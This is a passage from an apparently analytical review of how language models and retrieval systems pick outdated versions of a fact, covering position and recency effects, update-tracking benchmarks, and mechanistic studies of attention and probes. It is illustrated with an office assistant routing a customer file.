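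Restoring the original sequence moves every passage at once and makes the text easier to follow, so these gains are not evidence of primacy, recency or a preference for any other position.

Putting retrieved text in a sensible order cannot make up for selecting the wrong text. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) re-sorted sentences that BM25 had selected from patients' records. Accuracy was 1.2% in time order and 2.4% in rank order. A different selection method, which also presented its sentences in time order, reached 25.3%.

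### Longer lists of results

Position can matter more as the search returns more items. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested GPT-4o and three open models that read images as well as text. In one experiment, only one of the charts in the prompt contained the answer, and the researchers placed that chart in each position in turn. They measured position sensitivity as accuracy in the best positions minus accuracy in the worst.

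As the number of charts rose from 3 to 20, this gap grew from 0.024 to 0.118 for Llama-3.2-11B and from 0.107 to 0.152 for GPT-4o. Accuracy fell in the middle of the list but changed little at the ends. For Llama, the researchers fitted the formula

position sensitivity = 0.035 × ln(*k*) + 0.010

where *k* is the number of charts. Each doubling of the list adds about 2.4 percentage points to the gap. The exact slope is uncertain, because the paper's text gives a smaller rise for Llama (from 0.030 to 0.085) than its table does. Some of the rise could be due to chance, since the best and worst of 20 noisy scores tend to be further apart than the best and worst of three. But scores varied by only about 0.01 between repeated runs, which seems too little to explain all of it.

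This result is compatible with Cuconasu and colleagues' because the chart experiment moved an item that the researchers knew to be correct, while a live system has only its search ranking to go by. Cuconasu and colleagues also tested lists of ten passages, and reordering helped hardly more than it did with five. A bad position does more harm in a longer list, but lengthening the list does not help the system identify which record to put in a good position.

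### Position inside a document

Search engines can also have position effects, because a dense retriever's embedding of a document may depend more on some parts of the text than on others. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested whether training determines which parts count most.

The researchers divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that only one part could answer. They kept a question only if three rerankers all matched it to the intended part. They then trained eight models of varied design on four sets of about 41,000 examples each. The answers were always at the beginning in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. In the fourth, the answers were spread evenly across the three parts.

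All eight models were best at finding a document when the answer was in the part their training had emphasised. Each search received a score from 0 to 1, which was higher when the right document was nearer the top of the first ten results. After training on beginnings, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 when the answer was in the first 100 characters and 0.407 when it came after the first 500. After training on endings, it scored 0.415 and 0.702 for the same two positions. Balanced training produced the most even results for every model.

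Different parts of an article also contain different kinds of information, so Yu and colleagues moved the same passage to different positions in the same document. For two of the models, moving it changed search scores by 17 to 38 points after skewed training and by less than one point after balanced training. Position itself was therefore the main cause.

The bias affected the answers. Yu and colleagues used the same answering model, Qwen3-8B, throughout and changed only the retriever, which supplied one document per question. The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct wording, on a scale from 0 to 100.

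| Position of answers in the retriever's training | Answer in first 100 characters | Answer after first 500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 52.3 | 28.9 |
| Middle | 41.7 | 35.6 |
| End | 33.0 | 51.7 |
| Balanced | 47.5 | 45.4 |

Supplying five documents raised the scores, but the retriever trained on beginnings still had a gap of 21.7 points. When the search missed the right document, the answering model did worse than on the same questions with no documents, apparently because it declined to answer.

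The bias toward beginnings came from the retriever, although someone who saw only the answers might conclude that Qwen3-8B had a primacy effect. Causal masking, one proposed cause of primacy in prompts, cannot fully explain the retriever's bias, because half of the retrievers in the study used bidirectional attention and their biases still followed their training data.

Retrievers in use may well favour the beginnings of documents, because the relevant text in common training sets tends to be there. Retrievers with this bias can score higher on standard tests. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark with most of its evidence near the beginning of documents, the retrievers trained on beginnings averaged 0.491 and the balanced ones 0.357. A retriever chosen for its score on such a test could miss the September rule in the last lines of the meeting record. Saving the rule as its own short record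 should avoid most of this problem.

### Recency as a setting

Some agents favour recent records because a designer built that preference into the search. A well-known example is *Generative Agents* (2023), which used an LLM to control characters in a simulated town. Each character had a store of observations, and the system scored every record before choosing which ones to put in the prompt:

score = *a* × recency + *b* × importance + *c* × relevance

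Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the system last retrieved the record, so it halves in just under six days. The LLM rates the record's importance from 1 to 10 when the system creates the record. Relevance is how close the record's embedding is to the query's. The system rescales all three to between 0 and 1, and the designers set *a*, *b* and *c* to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

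Suppose the office assistant uses this formula and has room in its prompt for only one version of the customer-file rule. It retrieved the June rule yesterday but has not retrieved the September rule since storing it 30 days ago. The importance and relevance figures below are invented, and all the values are rescaled.

| | June rule (auditor) | September rule (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.89 | 0.03 |
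| Importance | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Score with *a* = 1 | 2.09 | 1.63 |
| Score with *a* = 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.61 |

With a recency weight of 1, the system fetches the June rule and the file goes to the auditor. With a weight of 0.2, it fetches the September rule and the file goes to the legal team. The result changes at a weight of about 0.47. The records and the language model are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a number that the designer chose. The effect's resemblance to human recency is therefore weak evidence about how the model works. Later systems such as *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, also have an adjustable recency weight.

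In this example, a high recency weight favours the older rule because the formula measures recency from the last retrieval. If it measured from the date of storage, the June rule's recency would be close to zero and the September rule would score higher at either weight. Each retrieval also resets a rule's recency, so an outdated rule that the agent has already fetched has an advantage in the next search.

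A search can also favor recent text without a designer choosing that preference. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven LLMs rerank 100 passages for each query, then added false publication dates and had the models rerank the passages again. The passage in first place got the oldest date, 1926, and the one in last place got the newest, 2025. The average date in the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years later after the second ranking than after the first, depending on the model and the test collection, and one passage moved 95 places.

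These figures may overstate the preference for new dates. The passages in the top ten started with the oldest dates, so replacing any of them would have made the top ten newer. Fang and colleagues also compared pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They put an old date on the passage the model had preferred and a new date on the other, and the model's choice changed in up to 25% of pairs on average. Any change here also counts as a preference for the newer date. Repeating both tests with the same date on every passage would show how often the models change their rankings for other reasons.

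## How to test whether earlier versions of a fact block the current one

*StaleBench* (2026) found that similarity search over a store outside the prompt often ranks an outdated version of a fact above the current one. Even when all four versions of the customer-file rule reach the prompt, the model has to pick the September one. To test whether the older versions make this harder, the investigator has to vary the number of versions and ask for the current value each time. Changing only their order cannot show this, because the number of versions stays the same.

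### The update test

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned the psychologists' A-B, A-C lists into a test for language models. The model reads a stream of pairs, each made up of a key (the thing that changes) and a value. A small stream for the office assistant might have three keys with four values each:

> customer files: sales; invoices: accounts; customer files: marketing; contracts: directors; invoices: payroll; contracts: purchasing; customer files: auditor; contracts: archive; invoices: treasury; customer files: legal; contracts: registry; invoices: tax

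The prompt names the three keys before the stream and asks for their current values after it. The correct answers are legal, tax and registry. Updates to different keys come in random order, except that the same key never appears twice in a row.

Suppose the model answers "auditor, tax, registry", which gets two out of three right. The kind of error matters too. "Auditor" is an outdated value of the right key, the error expected from proactive interference. "Payroll" would belong to another key, and "warehouse" would be made up. Among the outdated values, "auditor" is the most recent and "sales" is the first.

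The answer format can hide how many of a model's errors come from outdated versions of a fact. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B about preferences that users had changed. It got about 70% of the questions right both when it wrote its own answers and when it chose from a list. Outdated preferences made up 82% of its errors when it wrote its own answers, but 29% when it chose from a list.

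### How accuracy falls as updates accumulate

Wang and Sun used 46 keys, each a category such as "landform", and gave every key between 3 and 400 values. The longest stream had 18,400 pairs, all but 46 of them outdated. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, or weights. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values per key, *n*:

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* × ln(*n*)

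Here *a* and *b* differ from model to model. Each doubling of *n* lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 10 values to 20 lowers it about as much as going from 200 to 400. The largest models and those in the next size group all started with perfect accuracy. The largest were still fairly accurate at 400 values, but all except one in the next group fell to zero.

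The gradual decline in accuracy depends on presenting the updates in random order. When Wang and Sun presented them in strict sequence, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to near zero. A model may therefore score almost perfectly on a sequential test with 50 updates and still fail with 100.

### Separating old values from long prompts

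Adding updates also lengthens the prompt, so either interference or length could lower accuracy. To separate the two, Wang and Sun kept all 46 keys in the stream, with 125 or 350 values each, and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it reported two keys, but less than 5% accurate when it reported all 46. The number of keys reported did not change the length of the stream, so length alone cannot explain the drop.

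The number of outdated values per key did not change either, and each of the two keys that Maverick reported so well had at least 124. The number of answers the model had to find and write out at once did change. Wang and Sun treat this as a further load on a single capacity for resisting interference, but a separate limit on answering many questions together would give the same result.

Guo and colleagues used a more direct control. Each of their prompts asked about one variable and included enough unrelated lines to reach a fixed length. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had only one value. The table shows its accuracy when the variable also had outdated values.

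| Outdated values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

Of the 333 wrong answers in these tests, including those with four outdated values, 331 were outdated values of the right variable and none was invented. Larger models handled more outdated values before they started making errors. With 64 outdated values in 320 lines, GPT-4o returned an outdated value in 7 of 50 prompts and Llama-3.1-70B in 16, but both answered every prompt of the same length correctly when nothing had been overwritten. This comparison is the clearest evidence that outdated values themselves cause errors. Longer prompts make the errors more frequent but do not cause them on their own.

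The same model can do much better in a test that looks similar. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) repeatedly updated one attribute of one person, such as mood or occupation. Qwen2.5-7B was at least 96% accurate with up to 32 values and 81% accurate with 64. The current value always comes last in that design, so a model can score 100% by repeating the last value it read. In Guo and colleagues' prompts, unrelated lines could follow the current value. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati also found that storing each weight in 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, lowered Qwen's accuracy at 64 values from 81% to 68%.

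Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, found that old values had hardly any effect in a more practical task. Their models read a log of permissions that administrators had granted, withdrawn and restored, then judged whether a service could write to a database. The score was the probability that a model rated a permitted request above a forbidden one, so guessing would give 0.5. Raising the number of events about the service in question from 3 to 17 changed the score by less than 0.02 for two Qwen models. Adding events about other services, or making the log longer, lowered it by 0.07 to 0.13.

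Given the uncertainty in these figures, old values could still have an effect of up to about 0.07. The task also has only two possible answers. When grants and withdrawals alternate, about half of the outdated events agree with the current one, so extra events do not add new wrong answers as they do in the update test. Old values may therefore harm an agent's yes-or-no decisions less than its choice among many recipients.

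### Telling the model to ignore old values

Wang and Sun tested whether it helps to tell the model which information is out of date. They placed an instruction after most of a key's outdated values, telling the model to forget all previous updates to that key. At 100 updates per key, this improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction, so the instruction changed which outdated values the model returned more than it reduced their influence.

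Another prompt asked the model to work out where in the stream the answers would be. Models correctly said the answers would be at the end, but did no better at reporting them. Letting models reason at length before answering helped in only one of four comparisons, and there it improved only the weakest model.

Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end. It consisted of a question about the current values and a reply from the assistant, followed by a new message introducing the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates per key as it normally did with 30 to 45, probably because it treated the earlier updates as part of a finished task. This is a poor solution for an agent that also has to answer questions about the past, such as which customer-file rule applied in January.

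Wang and Sun contrast these results with human memory. They cite earlier working-memory experiments in which people's recall stopped getting worse after a certain number of updates, and in which people could set old information aside when told to. But Wang and Sun report no results from people on their own test, and nobody has shown that a person could track 46 categories through thousands of updates, the scale at which the models fail.

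### Asking for the first value or the last

Chattaraj and Raj gave models identical streams and asked for either the first value of each key or the last. Asking for the first value measures retroactive interference, and asking for the last measures proactive interference. They again used 46 keys, which appeared between 3 and 300 times each, and 39 models completed every level.

With three presentations per key, the models averaged 94% on both questions. Accuracy for the first value was still 96% at 50 presentations, then fell to 73% at 100 and 25% at 300. For the last value it was only 3% at 300. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's results as an endurance score, the area under its accuracy curve:

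endurance = ∫ accuracy d(log₁₀(*N* + 1)), from *N* = 3 to *N* = 300

*N* is the number of presentations. A model that is always right scores about 188. All 39 models scored higher for first values than for last values. The gap was small for Claude Opus 4.5 (178 for first values, 170 for last) and large for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (186 and 22).

Some of these scores are hard to trust. GPT-5 and o1 share a first-value score of 186.4, although at 300 presentations GPT-5's accuracy was 38% and o1's was 100%. Even if GPT-5 was perfect up to 200 presentations and its accuracy then fell in a straight line to 38%, its score could not exceed about 182, because the last part of the curve is 0.175 wide and the drop would lower the score by 0.175 × 62 / 2, or 5.4 points. Five other models, from three companies, all have a first-value score of exactly 162.5. These oddities do not directly affect the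 average accuracies, but they weaken conclusions based on individual models' scores.

The two questions may also differ in difficulty for a reason unrelated to interference. Chattaraj and Raj describe a stream of 46 initial pairs followed by mixed updates. If all the first values come in one block at the top, a model can find them in the first 46 lines, while the last values are scattered. In a random stream, someone reading backwards would pass about 200 pairs on average before finding every key's last value, and more than 150 of those pairs would be outdated. A fairer comparison would also end the stream with a block of 46 final values, or mix up the first values as thoroughly as the last.

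Long streams may not fit in a model's context window. Chattaraj and Raj include GPT-3.5-Turbo among the models with complete results, but its window of about 16,000 tokens is far too small for 13,800 pairs, and they do not explain how they handled the excess. If a system cut off the end of the stream, it would keep the first values and lose the last ones. This could exaggerate the gap for models with small windows, though not for the many models that can fit the whole stream.

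### Whether models reverse the human pattern

Chattaraj and Raj conclude that models reverse the usual human pattern. But the human pattern depends on the delay before the test. In Underwood's 1948 experiment, people no longer recalled the second list better than the first after two days.

Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, offer an explanation of why, after people learn two lists of pairs, proactive interference grows with delay. In their model, people store each pair with features of the situation in which they learned it, and a memory is easier to retrieve when the present situation shares more of those features. Just after people learn the second list, the situation is still much like the one in which they learned it, which gives that list an advantage. The list loses this advantage as time passes and the situation comes to resemble neither of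 the two in which they learned the lists. Wixted writes that contrary evidence discredited an older theory, which held that learning the second list weakened memories of the first, and that these memories later recovered by themselves and began to compete.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the situation just after learning matches the second list with a strength of 0.9 and the first with a strength of 0.3, and that each list's chance of being recalled is proportional to its strength. The second list is then recalled 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, of the time. If its strength later falls to 0.3 while the first list's stays the same, it is recalled half the time.

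A model answers as soon as it has processed the stream, so the closest human comparison is an immediate test, in which people recall the newer list better. Models show the opposite pattern at high loads. The contrast would be weaker if people were tested two days later.

The loads also differ, since a standard human experiment replaces each association once, while the models' streams replaced each value up to 299 times. At three presentations per key, the level closest to the human design, the models showed no difference between the two questions. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that a lot of earlier learning can shift people towards proactive interference too. To establish a reversal, researchers would need to give people and models the same stream of updates with the same delay.

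### Do larger models resist better?

Wang and Sun found that larger models were more resistant to interference. Among 30 open models, size and context length together explained 26% of the variation in endurance, and only size made a significant difference. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in scores for first values but just 6% for last values.

Many of the model sizes in the second study are estimates, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish them. The estimates include 2.5 trillion parameters for both GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, and 2 trillion for o3-mini but 30 billion for o4-mini. Such errors could hide a real benefit of size or make one appear where none exists.

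Llama 3.1 is a better guide because its sizes are public.

| Llama 3.1 model | Endurance, first value | Endurance, last value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| 70 billion | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| 405 billion | 141.7 | 57.2 |

Recall of first values improved steadily with size, but the largest model was no better than the smallest at reporting last values. Design also matters. Wang and Sun found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, did no better than ordinary models of similar total size. Chattaraj and Raj had more of these models in their sample, which may be one reason they found a weaker relationship with size. Greater size often delays the failure, as it did in the tests by Guo and colleagues, but it is a poor predictor of how a particular model will do.

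### Do models invent values?

Wang and Sun report that under the heaviest loads, models increasingly returned values that had never appeared in the prompt. Chattaraj and Raj found almost no such errors. When they asked for the last value of a key, 56.1% of errors were other values of the same key, 42.5% were missing answers and 0.2% were invented values.

A difference in definitions is unlikely to explain this. Even if Wang and Sun had counted values from other keys as inventions, the equivalent figure in the second study would be only 0.9%. The choice of models and the treatment of failed runs may matter more. Chattaraj and Raj excluded sessions in which a model reported fewer than half of the keys, and its answers may have been worst in those sessions. The studies agree that most errors at low loads are outdated values. These are more dangerous for an agent than invented values, because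 an outdated team still has a working email address and an invented one probably does not.

### Which outdated value comes back

The studies also disagree about which outdated value a model returns.

| Study | Values the model reports | With few updates | With many updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Sun | 46 | Usually one just before the current value | Values from much earlier, including the first few |
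| Chattaraj and Raj | 46 | Mostly values from early in the stream | Values from all parts of the stream, with an average position near the middle |
| Guo and colleagues | 1 | Usually the most recent outdated value | Mostly recent outdated values |

The results conflict most when a key has only two outdated values. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B returned the more recent one in all 54 of its errors. Chattaraj and Raj found that such errors tended towards early values, with an average position of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they also report that only 14% returned the first value. Those two figures are hard to reconcile with just two outdated values, so it is unclear how much the studies disagree. The office assistant would send the file to the auditor if it preferred the most recent outdated value, and to the sales or marketing team if it preferred early ones.

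The layout of the stream may explain part of the conflict. If the stream in the second study began with a tidy block of first values, a model that had to report 46 values might have copied some of them from that block. Guo and colleagues asked for one value, and their streams had no such block. Mixing up the first values would test this explanation.

Guo and colleagues found that recent outdated values still had an advantage over older ones after more updates. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an outdated answer, it returned the most recent outdated value 81% of the time with four outdated values and 44% of the time with eight, compared with 25% and 12.5% by chance. With 64 outdated values, each of GPT-4o's seven errors was one of the two most recent.

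### When someone mentions an old value again

Outdated values can also reappear in a conversation. An October email about something else might quote the June rule. Guo and colleagues tested this with 1,200 conversations in which users changed their preferences for music, meals and ways of learning. In half of them, the user mentioned the most recent outdated preference again shortly before the question.

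Qwen2.5-7B gave an outdated preference in 84.8% of the conversations where the user had just mentioned an old preference again, compared with 14.5% of those without such a mention. Nearly all of its outdated answers in the first group were the value the user had just repeated. But the user said they were "still thinking about" the old option, which could mean that they had gone back to it.

The researchers therefore changed the wording to say that the preference was an earlier choice and no longer current. Qwen's rate of outdated answers fell to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's from 19% to zero. Much of the original effect came from the models reading an unclear sentence in a reasonable way.

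Position still mattered for Qwen after this correction. In another 600 pairs of conversations, the same clearly worded mention appeared either close to the question or far from it, while every other update stayed in the same place. Qwen gave outdated answers in 36.7% of conversations when the mention was close and 14.8% when it was distant. GPT-4o gave none in either case. An email that quotes an old rule may therefore mislead a weaker model even if the sender states plainly that the rule has lapsed.

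### Results on newer models

Newer models can handle many more updates. Guo and colleagues built 36 conversations in which a record, such as a meeting room or delivery route, had 256 outdated values before the current one. GPT-4o, allowed to reason briefly, gave the current value in only 4 and an outdated value in the other 32. It answered all 36 correctly when the same updates applied to a different record. When the outdated values belonged to the record being asked about, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly.

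GPT-5 did much worse in Chattaraj and Raj's tests, with an endurance score of 99 out of 188 for last values. It had to report 46 values in those tests but only one here, where it also reasoned before answering. Either difference could explain the lower score. A perfect score on a single question is not good evidence that a model can report the current state of a whole project.

Strong models still fail on some long histories. Guo and colleagues wrote 40 logs, each with 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files among 16 numbered slots. The model had to say what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of the 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Another nine of Opus's responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. When a snapshot listed the final contents of every slot, both models answered all 40 correctly.

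### Interference or state tracking

These logs require the model to follow a chain of moves and get each one right. Suppose parcel A starts in slot 1. The first operation swaps slots 1 and 2, and the second swaps slots 2 and 3. Parcel A is now in slot 3, but no line in the log records that. In the update test, by contrast, a single line contains the current value, and the model only has to choose that line over older ones.

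In one of its wrong answers, Opus worked backwards from the end and traced the parcel correctly through 210 moves, then picked the wrong slot at the next one. Everything after that was wrong, even though no old value had displaced a current one.

All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had once been in the slot, but this is weak evidence of proactive interference. There were only 16 items, and a slot's contents would change a few hundred times in a log of this length, so almost any wrong answer would name a former occupant. The perfect scores on snapshots are also inconclusive, because the snapshots were much shorter than the logs as well as easier to read.

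A small follow-up suggests that finding the relevant moves is a large part of the difficulty. Sol failed the first four trial logs it received. It solved all four when the researchers cancelled the irrelevant operations but kept every move needed for the answer, and also when they inserted a correct list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. Four logs are too few to show how much each change helps, but a long chain of moves alone was not enough to make Sol fail.

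The permission logs that Guo and Guo used also require some tracking, because a grant can expire or depend on group membership. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.95 out of 1 after 256 events and 0.87 after 1,024. It scored 0.99 when given the current state instead of the longer log. For both kinds of log, an agent could avoid much of the difficulty by having ordinary software apply each change as it happens and keep a current record for the model to read.

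Agents have to act on a changed rule more often than they have to follow a parcel through hundreds of moves. Guo and colleagues tested how models handle such changes, using 24 booking and scheduling problems in which users revised or withdrew requirements. Each problem had one best plan under the final requirements. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each received 96 prompts with the full history and gave the best plan in 88 to 95 of them. The other responses were cut off, badly formatted or missing, and none of the usable plans followed an outdated requirement.

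## Why a model picks an outdated value it could have avoided

Suppose all four rules on customer files reach the prompt and the model still answers "auditor". It may have lost the September rule, so that no trace of "legal" remains in its calculations when it answers. Or the trace may still be there, but an older rule determines the answer. Psychologists similarly distinguish a memory that is gone from one that a person can't reach, and they use hints to test which it is, as Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle did with the indoor games. With a language model, researchers can look for the missing fact directly if the model's weights are public, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models, not from GPT-5 or Claude.

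### Reading the current value inside the model

Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. The model computes its next word from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. It converts weighted sums of the numbers into a probability for each possible answer.

Guo and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using their 1,200 conversations about changing preferences. The preferences had 21 possible values, seven each for music, meals and ways of learning. They tested each probe only on conversations it had not been trained on. When the model had answered with an outdated value, the probes still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3.2% to 6.4%, close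 to the 4.8% expected from random guessing.

The last layer therefore usually still encoded the current value. The value was a little harder to read than when the model answered correctly, with probe scores about seven points lower after adjusting for prompt length.

A probe can score high even if the model does not use this information. The probe learned its weights from the right answers, and they differ from those of the model's output layer. A probe can also learn patterns in the test. In these conversations, a preference the user mentioned again just before the question was never the current one, so a probe could learn to discount it.

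The ambiguous wording of that mention is also a problem, because 507 of Qwen's 589 outdated answers came from conversations that contained it. The model may have registered the latest update and then treated the mention as a change of mind. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the internal measurements on the conversations with clearer wording.

The researchers tested whether the answer could still change in the last layer. They used the probe's weights to find a direction away from the competing value and towards the current one, then pushed the hidden state that way. The original type of error then persisted less often than after an equally large push in a random direction, by 39.5 percentage points in Qwen and 69.5 in Llama. The same push near the middle layers had almost no effect. Because the researchers used the right answer to choose the direction, this test shows that the output can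 change late, but not what caused the error.

### From attention to cause

Each attention layer contains several heads, each of which weighs the earlier tokens independently. A head scores an earlier token by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key, computed from that earlier token.

Guo and colleagues measured how much attention went to outdated values at the point where the model answers:

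old-value share = attention to outdated values / (attention to outdated values + attention to the current value)

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an outdated answer than when it was right. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers call the tilt towards outdated values attention drift. They also compared conversations of the same length with and without conflicting updates. The updates shifted attention towards outdated values in all five models with reliable controls, even when the answer was right. Some drift is therefore common and often harmless, and its correlation with errors in one model does not show that it causes them.

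To test for a cause, the researchers built a successful twin for each of 120 prompts that Qwen had failed. The twin had the same values in the same places, but its earlier lines assigned them to other variables. For the office assistant, this would be like changing "customer files: auditor" to "parking permits: auditor". They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured the gap between the model's scores for the current and outdated answers:

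recovery = 100 × (gap after replacement − gap in failed run) / (gap in successful run − gap in failed run)

If the gap is −2 in the failed run, +2 in the successful run and 0 after the replacement, recovery is 50%.

| Component replaced in Qwen2.5-7B | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the outdated assignments | 49.2% |
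| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Keys of all assignments | 11.1% |
| Query at the end of the prompt | 11.2% |

The late hidden states already hold much of the answer, so replacing them would probably have helped regardless of what had gone wrong earlier. The result for the outdated keys is more informative because it shows that about half of the gap depended on how well the outdated lines matched the question. Replacing the current line's key made the results worse, perhaps because the original key contained some sign that the line was an update.

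Finding the individual heads responsible takes many more trials, so Guo and colleagues used Pythia-160M, which has only 144 heads. They used one set of examples to find heads that promoted outdated values, then removed those heads while the model answered other examples. This corrected 38.4% of 73 errors. Removing any heads can change some answers, so they also tested 64 random sets, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the original set. Removing these corrected 8.7% of the errors on average, and nearly all the sets corrected less than 30%. However, removing the heads that favoured the current value caused barely more outdated answers than random removal did.

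Two of Pythia's attention heads gave the current value 75% and 57% of their attention when the model answered correctly, but 40% and 8% when it answered wrongly. What they passed on from the current value when they attended to it hardly changed, so the fault was in where they attended.

A model can also favour the current value at first and switch to an outdated one later. Pythia did this in 82 of 121 failures, switching only as it processed text after the update. Replacing the update's key with one from a successful run corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update. The same replacement corrected only 8.7% when the question came after the rest of the conversation, which mentioned an outdated value again. Over this stretch, the probe's mean probability for the current value fell from 0.81 to 0.35, so this small model was losing information about the current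 value as well as favouring an outdated one.

Choosing between versions of a fact also seems to differ from looking up a fact with only one version. Guo and colleagues ranked Qwen's attention heads twice, first by how much they attended to the latest of several assignments, then by how much they copied a fact that was assigned only once. Only two of the top eight heads in the first ranking were among the top sixteen in the second. This is another reason not to judge how an agent handles changed rules by its score on simple lookups.

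### How many weak competitors beat a strong one

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a simplified transformer that has one layer. It copies each value with a probability equal to the attention that value receives. Attention weights come from a calculation called softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose each of *k* outdated values has score *s*, and the current value has a lead of *d*, so that its score is *s* + *d*. Its share is

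e^(*s* + *d*) / (e^(*s* + *d*) + *k* × e^*s*) = e^*d* / (e^*d* + *k*)

With a lead of 3, e^*d* is about 20, so the current value counts for as much as twenty outdated ones.

| Outdated values (*k*) | Share of the current value when *d* = 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 64 | 24% |

The current value's score is the same in every row. To keep its share at 95%, its lead would have to grow from about 2.9 with one outdated value to 7.1 with 64. When plotted against the logarithm of *k*, the share follows an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle, similar to the fall in accuracy that Wang and Sun found under repeated updates.

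Dilution alone does not produce a wrong answer. With 64 outdated values, the current value gets 24% of the attention and each outdated one gets about 1.2%. A model that always gives its most likely answer, as most of the models in these tests did, would still choose the current value. It would choose an outdated value only if at least one of them scored much higher than the rest, or if the current value lost its lead.

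Both happened in Pythia, with only four outdated values. In one head, the current value led the strongest outdated one by an average of 1.70 on correct answers and trailed it by 0.26 on errors. In another, it led by 1.86 on correct answers and trailed by 6.31 on errors. More outdated values give more chances for one of them to score well, but the formula does not predict which one.

A more recent position does not guarantee that a value gets more attention either. Many models encode distance by rotating queries and keys, so part of the attention score rises and falls like a wave as distance grows. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a single wave repeats every ten tokens. When the current value is one token back and an outdated value is five tokens back, the odds favour the current value by about 6 to 1. If both move five tokens further back, the odds reverse, although the values are still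 in the same order. Real models combine many waves and can learn other signs of order, so the example shows only that the encoding alone does not ensure that the model favours the latest value.

The formula also implies that unrelated lines should not affect the odds between the current and outdated values, as long as the scores of those two values stay fixed. But in the overwrite tests, adding unrelated lines led to more errors. The added lines must have changed the scores, and the one-layer account does not predict by how much.

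### Redirecting attention and adding reminders

If misplaced attention causes the error, moving the attention should correct it. Guo and colleagues tested this with a method they call attention routing. A program finds the current and outdated values in the conversation. Just before the model answers, the program adds β to the current value's attention scores in selected heads and subtracts β from those of the outdated values. This raises *d* in the formula above by 2β. With 64 outdated values and an initial *d* of 3, a β of 2 would raise the current value's share from 24% to 94%.

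The table compares the accuracy of routing with that of a reminder on 960 conversations. The reminder states the current value in a message placed before the question. The program chose β separately for each prompt in five models and used a fixed β in the other two.

| Model | Choice of β | No help | Routing | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Each prompt | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
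| Llama-3.1-8B | Each prompt | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Each prompt | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each prompt | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Each prompt | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

Routing worked better in both Llama models and in Gemma, while the reminder worked better in Mistral and all three Qwen models. With routing, at least 98% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct. Applying the bias at random positions changed average accuracy by less than half a point, and reversing its direction lowered accuracy in every model. These results are good evidence that attention to these values affects the answer, including in Llama, where the earlier comparison found no clear difference between right and wrong answers. They do not show that attention caused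 all of the original errors, since a strong enough bias could overcome a fault with another cause. These conversations also included the ambiguous mentions, so part of the gain may come from imposing the program's interpretation of them.

Both methods require a program that has already identified the current value and so could have answered the question itself. Guo and colleagues' program relied on a fixed list of variables and values and on known phrasings of an update. Routing also requires labelled examples for choosing the heads and access to the model's internal calculations. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet usually lacks that access, so it could add reminders but not route attention.

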